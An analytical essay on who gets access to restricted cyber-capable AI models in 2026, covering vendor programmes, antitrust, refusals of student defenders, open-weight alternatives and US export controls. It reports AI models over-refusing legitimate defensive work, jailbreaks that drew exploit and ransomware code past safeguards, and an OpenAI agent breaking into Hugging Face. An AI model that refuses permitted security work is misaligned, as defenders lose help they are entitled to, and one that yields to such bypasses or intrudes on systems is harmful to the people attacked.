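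Security firms often announce that an AI company has accepted them. In Channel Insider's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cyber Program with New Tools*, a Check Point executive calls the firm "one of a select group of security vendors chosen" and "uniquely positioned" to bring the technology to customers. OpenAI's partner page lists Check Point and 15 other security companies.

ArmorCode, which helps companies decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, announced in August that it had joined Anthropic's programme. Its chief product officer said customers would get "an accurate picture of real risk". *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the company had gained access to Anthropic's "most advanced" models. This was an overstatement. A week later, Anthropic said the programme covered its Opus and Sonnet models, with access to the more capable Mythos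 still to come.

Acceptance shows that the firm passed the AI company's checks on its identity, purpose and account security, not that its products find more flaws or raise fewer false alarms. The firm may not even be able to use the model for clients. Kale (2026), in *The waitlist is not the control*, similarly warns that "vendor admission is not enterprise readiness". Early membership of Anthropic's programme was also no great distinction, since one early member was a one-person newsletter.

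A buyer can learn more by asking which tier the firm has, whether its approval covers customers, and which model runs the product. Many buyers won't ask, so a firm that an AI company turns down may also lose sales. Fair admissions therefore matter more to security vendors than to applicants who only want to protect themselves.

### Has commercial interest changed any decisions?

OpenAI and Anthropic both have an incentive to favour some applicants over others, but that doesn't show that either has done so. The clearest proof would be internal messages in which staff give a commercial reason for refusing an applicant. Without those, anyone judging the decisions has to ask whether security concerns explain them as well as commercial motives do.

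**Paying customers.** OpenAI says that a purchase "alone" does not guarantee access. Spending could still count in an applicant's favour, although OpenAI does not list it as a factor. Large customers can more easily find someone to ask. According to AWS's *Daybreak Red*, Amazon's cloud customers must get OpenAI's approval and then request the model through their account team, which can also advise them on eligibility. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) directs interested businesses to their security provider or OpenAI's sales team.

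Anthropic's rules differ by contract and by cloud platform, but they don't always benefit large customers. A customer with a committed contract who uses Mythos through a cloud provider has to complete an extra form and accept a private offer before the model becomes available. Anthropic said in October that this ensured the customer got its contracted discount. On Amazon Bedrock, one of the services through which Amazon sells AI models, only organisations with an exemption from data retention can use the programme, so Anthropic admits only the customers whose prompts it can't store. Anthropic normally requires a person to be able to review automated safety flags, which Bedrock doesn't support yet, and the exemption removes that requirement. Customers without an exemption can ask their account team about getting one. The rule helps customers with negotiating power, but it also makes Bedrock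 less useful to everybody else, so it does little to favour Amazon, a Glasswing partner.

**Suppliers and partners.** Ory makes the software that handles logins to OpenAI's services. Ory's *Fortifying the Front Line* announces that the company has joined OpenAI's programme and points out that any improvement to Ory's software also protects OpenAI. OpenAI therefore had a direct interest in admitting Ory. It also had strong security reasons, since a flaw in Ory's software could expose hundreds of millions of accounts and other companies use Ory's open-source code. Ory says its staff can use Daybreak Blue, the lower tier. OpenAI's partners also include Okta, another seller of login systems, so OpenAI did not reserve the programme for its own supplier. The case would look worse if OpenAI had rejected a login company of similar importance that it didn't rely on.

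The most suggestive evidence about how Anthropic treats rivals is when its own scanner, Claude Security, got Mythos. The scanner launched in the spring without it, as CRN's *Anthropic Launches Claude Security* noted. On August 21, Anthropic switched its scans to Mythos 5 and said the model was "coming soon" to partners' tools. In early October, other vendors could register interest in putting the restricted models into their products but couldn't yet apply. Anthropic has since opened applications for constrained defensive products. Its own scanner therefore had the model for at least six weeks before rivals could apply through the ordinary process, though Anthropic was already working with some partners and may have let them start sooner.

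Anthropic considers its scanner safe because users can't instruct the model directly, but that reason applies equally to a rival's scanner with the same limits. Anthropic knows its own product better, can monitor it directly and can turn it off at once, so it needed some time to examine other companies' designs. But it could have started taking applications on the day it released its own scanner. The delay favoured Anthropic over its rivals, though there is no public evidence that Anthropic intended this.

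There is also evidence that the AI companies don't shut out every competitor. *OpenAI’s Daybreak Challenges Anthropic in AI Cybersecurity Race* names Snyk, Qualys and Rapid7 among the participants in OpenAI's initiative, and Snyk's main business is finding flaws in code, which OpenAI's Codex Security also does. Admitting a rival can be profitable because the rival pays for every token, so OpenAI has less to lose from Snyk's success than an ordinary competitor would.

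**Publicity and legal protection.** Singh, writing in the competition-policy publication ProMarket, relays the criticism that the secrecy around Mythos was a "marketing gimmick". Singh notes that OpenAI once held back GPT-2 as possibly too dangerous, and that the predicted large-scale harm didn't follow its release. Keeping a model from the public makes it sound impressive, but the restriction on Mythos may also have been justified, because outside tests support the claim of unusual ability. ITPro's *Anthropic targets vulnerability detection gains with Claude Security public beta* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos Preview more capable at cyber tasks, and that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

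The legal motive is easier to find in the documents. A company officer must sign off on each service a firm offers through Anthropic, and OpenAI makes members responsible for staying within their approved scope. If a vendor's tool damages the wrong system, the AI company can point to these promises. Signatures also have a security purpose, since people take more care when they know they will answer for mistakes. If legal protection were the only aim, the companies could collect the signatures and skip monitoring, which costs them money and annoys customers.

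### Competition law and Project Glasswing

Singh argues that Glasswing may have broken Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements between businesses that restrain trade. One of Singh's two main concerns is that more than 40 powerful companies were privately exchanging technical details and good practices. The Justice Department holds that sharing information can be illegal even if nobody fixes prices. The other is that the members might have been jointly refusing to deal with outsiders, which courts can treat as illegal without weighing its benefits. Google could secure its browser with Mythos while smaller rivals had to wait. The security firm CrowdStrike was a member, but its smaller competitors were not.

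The second charge depends heavily on who chose the members. Section 1 covers agreements, and a company acting alone is generally free to choose its customers. The case for an illegal boycott is therefore weak if Anthropic picked the members by itself, even if its choice hurt the firms it left out, but much stronger if members helped decide which of their competitors to admit. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* reports that Anthropic collaborated with existing partners, among others, on the June expansion. It doesn't say whether those partners had any influence over decisions about individual applicants.

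Glasswing's original confidentiality terms also gave some support to Singh's concern about information. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* reports that the partners first asked for them. In a letter to Anthropic quoted by Quartz (2026), US Representative Josh Gottheimer argued that no contract should stop an organisation from "warning others" about urgent cyber risks. The partners had a security reason for secrecy, since attackers might target them. In May, Anthropic changed the terms so that partners could share what they learned with others who might have similar vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). Outsiders could then receive warnings but still couldn't use the model to search their own code.

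The main reply to the antitrust argument is that Glasswing's repairs also protect people outside the group, including the members' competitors, whereas an ordinary cartel harms its customers. This is a strong defence of sharing information about flaws, but a less convincing one of exclusive access. A small security firm gains little from CrowdStrike's safer software if CrowdStrike can also use what it learned from Mythos to win the firm's clients.

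Singh proposes that Anthropic and its partners ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a planned collaboration. Officials could examine how long the exclusive access would last, whether the security reasons justified it, and how members would avoid using the model to improve their commercial products. They could also require that members exchange only security information. The department could respond quickly, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it issued several letters to let medical suppliers cooperate on protective equipment.

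Such a letter wouldn't prevent the department from suing later, and it would cover the coalition as a whole, so a security firm that Anthropic had turned down would still have nobody to appeal to. The letter would have been most useful in April. Since October, security firms outside Glasswing have been able to apply for Mythos themselves. That weakens the complaint about exclusive access, but CrowdStrike and the other members got the model six months earlier.

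## Independent researchers, students and small organisations left outside

Security firms usually have staff to fill in application forms and clients who will vouch for them. Independent researchers, students and small organisations often have neither. The public evidence about what happened to them in 2026 is mainly a few blog posts, one news article and a study of older models.

### What blocked users reported

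In April 2026, a security tester asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for interesting patterns in the new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. According to *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026), Anthropic's filters blocked the question with an error message that linked to the application form for the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic approved the tester within days. The tester then got Claude Code to write ransomware, which Anthropic forbids even to approved users. This is a single anecdote, but in it the safeguards wrongly blocked a question about settings and missed a plainly prohibited request.

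techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is another single anecdote, from November, after Anthropic had reorganised its programme. An engineer asked Claude Code for easy security improvements to the engineer's own product. It found an oversight that one changed line would fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer objected to the terms of an exemption, which included a wait of several days, a passport or ID check and no guarantee of approval. Instead, the engineer used GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model running on European servers, to prove that the flaw existed, repair it and check the repair. The post doesn't include the prompts, so readers can't tell what set off the block. But it shows how an application process can put off an honest person who will never appear in its rejection figures.

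The July press reports amount to one piece of evidence. SecurityLab, a Russian news site, links to a TechCrunch article of July 23, and Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), published two days later, relays comments from the same researchers. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, said the models answered inconsistently and that their limits changed almost from day to day, even inside the vetted programmes. SecurityLab adds that the same prompt could get a full answer one day and a shortened one or a refusal the next. If so, even an approved tester can't promise a client that the work will be finished on time. An unnamed researcher at a maker of smartphone components, outside Anthropic's programme, said Anthropic's tools became almost useless once they detected security work.

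The other researchers wanted different things. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group, defended exploit writing as part of ordinary testing. Mark Dowd, a well-known vulnerability researcher, objected to large private companies deciding alone what is acceptable. Paolo Stagno, technical director of the exploit trading company Crowdfense, called the programmes infantilising, but his team wouldn't use a cloud service to find or exploit flaws anyway because it fears leaks. Giuseppe Cali uses AI to understand code and build supporting tools, but finds the bugs himself. Fewer refusals would help Thompson a great deal, but Stagno and Cali much less.

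Rejected applications are harder to document. None of these people describes a rejection, and neither July report says whether the smartphone researcher's employer had applied. The clearest cases of lost or delayed access involve the Daybreak Blue accounts that OpenAI removed after its own technical fault, and the applicants for Anthropic's Red Team Access who are waiting longer than the two-week target.

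### How often models refuse legitimate defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured wrongful refusals using requests known to be legitimate. They came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Across 2,390 exchanges between students and three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%, for an overall rate of 12.2%. The models refused most often when students asked for help hardening a system against attack (43.8%) or analysing malware (34.3%), and never when they asked for help reading logs.

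Besides flat refusals, these figures include answers that told the student to consult a professional or gave only vague guidance. The researchers, who work at the AI data company Scale AI, sorted the answers automatically by searching for typical phrases.

The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts. Vocabulary may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups contained different requests, and students who used those words may have been asking for riskier help.

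Saying the work was authorised didn't help either. Prompts that mentioned the competition or the defending team had a refusal rate of 21.8%, against 11.6% for the others. When the researchers removed these statements from the refused prompts and resubmitted them, the group's rate fell to 13.7%, though part of this drop may come from asking twice. The highest rate, 50%, was for prompts that contained both a suspicious word and a claim of authorisation, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten of these.

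Attackers also claim to have permission, so the finding is an argument for vetting as well as a complaint about refusals.

All three models date from 2024, before the classifiers and vetting programmes of 2026, and there seems to be no comparable study of current models. Refusal rates may have fallen because models understand context better, or risen because developers have added filters. *The safety penalty*, from Cisco's security research arm Talos, criticises refusals at length and advises security teams to record how often they occur, but gives no rates.

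Companies could also reduce wrongful refusals without checking anyone's identity. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that broad topic bans restrict legitimate defenders too much. They propose judging each request by its technical substance, including how much it would contribute to an attack, how much it would help defence and how often legitimate users need it. A request for help hardening a server would pass whoever sent it. A request for a working exploit for a new flaw would score high on both risk and benefit, so the company might still want to know who was asking.

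### The move to open-weight models

The best-known case of a defender switching models is Hugging Face, which OpenAI's test agents broke into in July. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that leading US models declined to analyse the data from the break-in, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI). Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue then argued that all defenders need powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones". He had a commercial reason to say this, since Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, but the US models had in fact refused to help.

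Researchers can also use an open-weight model without applying for access, and those who run one privately don't have to show an unpatched flaw to anybody. Open-weight models are cheaper too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese models, compared with roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

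Z.ai presented its model GLM-5.3 as an alternative to restricted access. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, it argued that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. But Z.ai also vetted access for a while. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it gave selected security partners access in August and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under a permissive licence.

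### How far behind the open models are

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded beginner to problems for an expert with over ten years' experience. It also tested them on simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI then compared their release dates with those of closed models that had similar scores. Through most of 2025, it had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

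*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), likewise found that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's cyber index to assess GLM-5.3. Most recently, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI on three new networks with stronger security.

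| Open-weight model | Test | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, short tasks | Best closed models of 4 months earlier |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | A leading closed model of almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | A leading closed model of 5 months earlier |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Barry, cyber index | Best closed models of 6–7 months earlier |
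| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights released in November 2026) | AISI, new simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5, released in June |

The estimates range from about four to seven months, which leaves room for dispute over when an open model caught up with Mythos Preview. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic that similarly capable models "have now arrived" (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Barry's estimate would put GLM-5.3 at the level of early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Irregular reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model but still behind the leaders (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Anthropic benefits from warnings about less guarded rivals, so the outside tests deserve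 more weight.

Restricting a model gives approved users a head start only until an equivalent is openly available. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August. If Anthropic is right that the two models are comparable, Glasswing's first members had a head start of nearly five months, those who joined on June 2 had less than three, and independent researchers, who could first apply for a Mythos model in October, had none. If Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first equivalent, independent researchers had a few weeks, minus the time it took to get approved.

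Defenders may have even less time once they start repairing flaws. Open-source developers often publish a fix in the source code before users receive the update. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for Firefox into working exploits. An attacker can thus learn about a flaw from its fix, even with a model that couldn't have found the flaw itself. Better access to restricted models would produce more fixes, but maintainers also need to get those fixes onto users' machines faster.

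### Whether attackers simply go elsewhere

Critics argue that vetting burdens honest people while attackers use other tools. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, told AsiaOne that restricting defenders while attackers still have capable models creates "an asymmetric disadvantage". That disadvantage exists only if the attackers' models are close substitutes for what the company restricts.

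Open-weight models are probably good enough for much ordinary cybercrime. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that tests by two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, put GLM-5.2 roughly level with leading US models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites the nonprofit SaferAI, which found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given. Z.ai added safeguards to GLM-5.3, but Fasano and colleagues bypassed them in 64% to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude.

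In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, and that a privately run AI agent could help with many of its tasks. Most gangs therefore need only a competent assistant that nobody else can monitor or switch off, not the world's best exploit writer, and open models already provide such an assistant. Cisco Talos says state-sponsored hackers banned by AI companies moved to models they ran themselves.

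The argument is much weaker for the hardest work. In Irregular's test, GLM-5.3 never completed 10 of the 13 attacks. CAISI scored Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was far behind the leading US models. GPT-6 Cyber is even further ahead. An attacker who needs a new exploit for a well-defended system would therefore lose a lot by using an open model. This leaves the critics with a poor case for opening the top tiers, although they have a good one for letting more people analyse malware or confirm a known flaw.

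A close substitute also helps the honest people whom vetting leaves out. If GLM-5.3 is good enough for a criminal, it will often be good enough for an engineer repairing a website, as techtipsy's case suggests. The critics therefore have to show that attackers can switch more easily than defenders. Cisco Talos argues that they can, because a team that wants to run its own model may wait months for the hardware and needs specialists whom few security teams employ. It says Hugging Face managed only because running models is its business. Campbell and colleagues add that defenders, unlike criminals, have to follow their organisation's rules on which tools they may use. These obstacles are serious for a hospital but small for a bug hunter, who can rent time on somebody else's copy of the model.

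### Students and teaching

Students need to practise offensive techniques before they have a track record, but safeguards block these techniques most readily. OpenAI's minimum age of 18 excludes school pupils, although many people discover the field through hacking contests while still at school. Older students can apply alone or through a university, but those who apply alone can get only the defensive tier.

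In the competition study, students were defending systems against live attacks by professionals, so a student who had to reword a refused request about hardening a server lost time that the attackers could use. The organiser of such a contest could make a stronger application for access than any contestant, because it owns every system involved and can show that the students have permission to work on them.

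A student with no track record can probably build one most practically by using an open-weight model. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched February's leading closed models at every difficulty level, and a beginner gains little from anything newer. At DeepSeek V4-Pro's prices, a long session on a practice network costs less than a cup of coffee. The student could then look for flaws in a small open-source program, report one privately to its maintainer, and later cite the public credit when applying to Anthropic or OpenAI for vetted access.

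This route has two drawbacks. A model that refuses nothing won't stop a 17-year-old who confuses a practice target with a real one, so a teacher has to explain the law and set limits. Newcomers also have to prove their ability with the weaker tool before getting the stronger one, while a graduate hired by a company with Red can use the restricted models without having published any findings.

Students may also lose some of their traditional teaching material. IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* describes how newcomers used to learn from each other's work, with one researcher publishing a technique, another building a tool for it and a third working out how to detect it. IBM suggests that researchers may gradually move away from this open sharing. If experienced researchers publish less, students will depend more on AI models for explanations of attacks, which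 those models may not provide.

### Hospitals, utilities and volunteer maintainers

Unlike students, small hospitals and utilities often qualify for access and can get subsidies, but they may have nobody to use the model. The credits pay for scans but not for the staff time needed to check the results. If a hospital's only technician can spare five hours a week for security and needs two hours to check each possible flaw, 60 findings from a free scan would take 120 hours of work, spread over 24 weeks. That is about as long as the six months in which OpenAI wants most of its $1 billion in subsidised access used.

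Open-weight models don't remove the difficulty for small organisations left outside vetted access. The Next Web reports the argument that a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so even a heavily compressed copy would fill about 160 gigabytes of memory, several times what an office computer has. A hospital can rent a hosted copy instead, but then it needs to be sure that the host will protect its patients' data and won't add its own filters.

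Cisco Talos suggests two arrangements that could suit organisations like this. One is a gateway that sends most requests to a leading model and passes any that the model refuses to a smaller, unrestricted one. A supplier could run this for many hospitals. The other is more speculative: the organisations in a sector would pay for a shared model and set its rules together. However, they might struggle to agree on the rules, and an attack on the whole sector would leave them all needing the same machines at the same time. Cisco has a commercial interest in such arrangements because it sells security services, but it belongs to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes, so it is not itself excluded.

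Volunteer maintainers received the most generous promise, free use of Glasswing's tools. Zemlin reports that Anthropic donated $4 million at the launch, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two open-source security initiatives, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. These bodies can direct help to projects that many others depend on. But a promise of free access doesn't show how many maintainers received it, and an established project may already have more reports than its volunteers can handle.

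In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) accepts that restricting the model is practical and gives large companies a useful head start, but worries that independent maintainers will have to deal with the results of other people's automated searches. A company with Red can find 50 flaws in a volunteer's library overnight and leave the volunteer to fix them with a weaker model. GPT-6 Cyber can also write patches, so the company could send a tested fix with each report, which would help the volunteer more than token credits.

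### What the companies changed

OpenAI changed course most visibly. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive in June. In July it admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access within about a week of the refusals, and in August it loosened the safeguards for everyone in Daybreak Blue doing the same kind of work, which is malware analysis and responding to break-ins. But Hugging Face was a prominent company that OpenAI's own agents had broken into, and a small firm attacked by criminals can't expect the same attention.

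Anthropic's October tiers gave new individual members a stronger model for a narrower range of work and spelled out what each tier permits. This partly provides the clearer rules that SecurityLab says researchers had asked for. These changes didn't help techtipsy in November, because they benefit only people who apply.

AsiaOne quotes Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, who warned against simply removing the guardrails and wanted "controlled capability allocation" instead of the same refusals for everyone. Both companies' tiers now roughly fit that description. Thompson goes further and proposes opening access more widely and punishing those who abuse it. That would suit work such as explaining malware, where one dishonest user can do limited damage before the company notices. It would suit exploit development less well, because an abuser keeps the exploit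 even after being caught.

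## The US government decides who may use the models

Until June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made the final decision on who could use their restricted models, although the White House had already tried to influence Anthropic's choices. By the end of that month, the US government had in effect taken two of Anthropic's models off the market and was approving the first customers for one of OpenAI's.

### A voluntary review

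On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which called for a voluntary review of models whose cyber abilities pass a threshold that officials set through classified testing. The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies as a "covered frontier model". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

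BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days for review and that some in the industry wanted 14. Open-weight models are about four to seven months behind the leading models, which gives defenders a head start. If open-weight developers keep to their own schedule, a 90-day review would use up roughly 40% to 75% of that head start, and a 30-day review 14% to 25%.

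The order rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model, so a company can formally decline the review. It also creates no legally enforceable rights, so an organisation left off the list of trusted partners can't sue under it.

One provision of the order could widen access. It told the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Few of these organizations would have met the 100-million-person standard that Anthropic used for most new Glasswing members.

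### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and Mythos 5 has fewer. At 5:21pm on Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. According to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, the department also threatened the company with prosecution.

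Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The cause turned out to be a report by researchers at Amazon, which supplies much of Anthropic's computing power. They found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

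Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outside experts agreed with it. Two days after the ban, 54 security professionals published an open letter asking the government to lift it, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*. They argued that any good coding assistant must be able to recognise insecure code, and that taking the best tools from defenders is dangerous while adversaries are advancing quickly. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who signed the letter, later reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose. William Wright, who runs Closed Door Security and didn't sign the letter, thought the reaction suggested that worries about jailbreaks were real, but he opposed the ban because cutting off critical industries so abruptly "creates chaos".

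The government's best defence is that it had to act before it could know how serious the problem was. Fable 5's safeguards were all that separated the public from a model that, by Anthropic's account, was better at exploiting software than all but the most skilled humans. Officials had learned that someone bypassed those safeguards within days of the launch. If the method worked for every kind of attack, leaving the model available could have let criminals spend the weekend collecting exploits that nobody could take back. If the method was narrow, a suspension would deprive customers of one model for a while, and they could use others. A short suspension was a reasonable response to that uncertainty, even if it later proved unnecessary.

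That defence doesn't explain why the order was about nationality. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users didn't need a jailbreak because it had fewer safeguards. The order stopped American attackers from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from everyone else.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

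The Commerce Department relied on its power to control exports. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The department can send a company an "is informed" letter, privately telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security notes that the department has regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

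Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two weaknesses in the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16. The letter covered foreign nationals from every country, but the rule it cited concerns military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The letter also didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible.

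The other weakness is that using Fable 5 may not count as an export. Under the department's rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released", or revealed. Users of Fable 5 send prompts and get answers but never see the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or its code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

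The department could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. But people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the finished program, with difficulty, and the rules don't treat showing a foreigner the finished program as an export. The department's argument is stronger for Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights directly, because access to the weights is probably a release. *Harvard Law Review* calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain". A legal technology company sued over the order on June 23. The department lifted the controls a week later, but that alone didn't settle whether it could impose them again.

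Members of Congress had trouble learning the basic facts. In a June 18 letter, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked the department whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and who would decide when access could resume. They requested answers by June 26 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

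### Two lists of approved users

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter, which removed the licence requirement for a list of named entities and for the foreign employees of those entities and of Anthropic. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline until July 1. This sequence makes sense if officials trusted known users more than safeguards. The companies use the same reasoning when they vet users themselves.

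To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, although the technique had exposed only capabilities that weaker models also had. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

OpenAI announced its own restriction on the same day. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI hadn't named them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the government's role more mildly, calling the customers partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". However, The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials approved access one customer at a time, and Quartz (2026) describes a "government-curated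 access list" that went beyond the voluntary review in the June order.

OpenAI agreed to the arrangement because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release, but said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". It argued that the restriction kept the best tools from developers, defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI also loses sales when its leading model is late, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is right. The same argument applies to OpenAI's own programme, which keeps the most permissive models from researchers who work alone. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on July 9, after CAISI had evaluated it and OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions.

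A government can favour some companies over others for political reasons, much as a company can favour some customers for commercial ones, and this administration had a motive to treat Anthropic worse. O'Brien recounts that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after it raised concerns about the use of AI in war, that Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and that Anthropic had sued. But the administration treated Anthropic and OpenAI less differently than this history might suggest. Anthropic's public model was offline for 18 days, and OpenAI's was limited to about 20 customers for 13 days. Anthropic fared worse because it had to withdraw a product it had already released, while OpenAI negotiated before its launch, having seen what happened to Anthropic. Two equally capable models held to different standards would be better evidence of favouritism,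 and the House members asked for the evaluations that could reveal this.

### Who was choosing in July

On July 14, the White House launched Gold Eagle, the software-flaw clearinghouse that the June order had called for. It collects reports from government and industry, decides which flaws are most urgent and coordinates repairs. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the administration hadn't said which agency would run it or how it would protect the sensitive information it received.

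Three days later, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) takes this to mean that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful* interprets the same report more cautiously, saying that Gold Eagle could let the White House choose who gets early access and that future releases could require its explicit approval. The White House denied that it was approving releases and said participation was voluntary.

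Both sides could be describing the same arrangement. The June order required nothing of the two companies, but they had just seen the Commerce Department use another power to shut down a model in one evening. A company in that position might let officials edit its partner list without an order. The claim that participation was voluntary would be more credible if a company had declined a review, released its model and suffered no consequences.

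The broader reading of CNBC's report is hard to believe for OpenAI's lower tier, which had thousands of members and admitted individuals mostly through automated checks. It is more plausible for the few organisations that get a new model first.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on August 3 that they had finished. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) adds that the White House wouldn't disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

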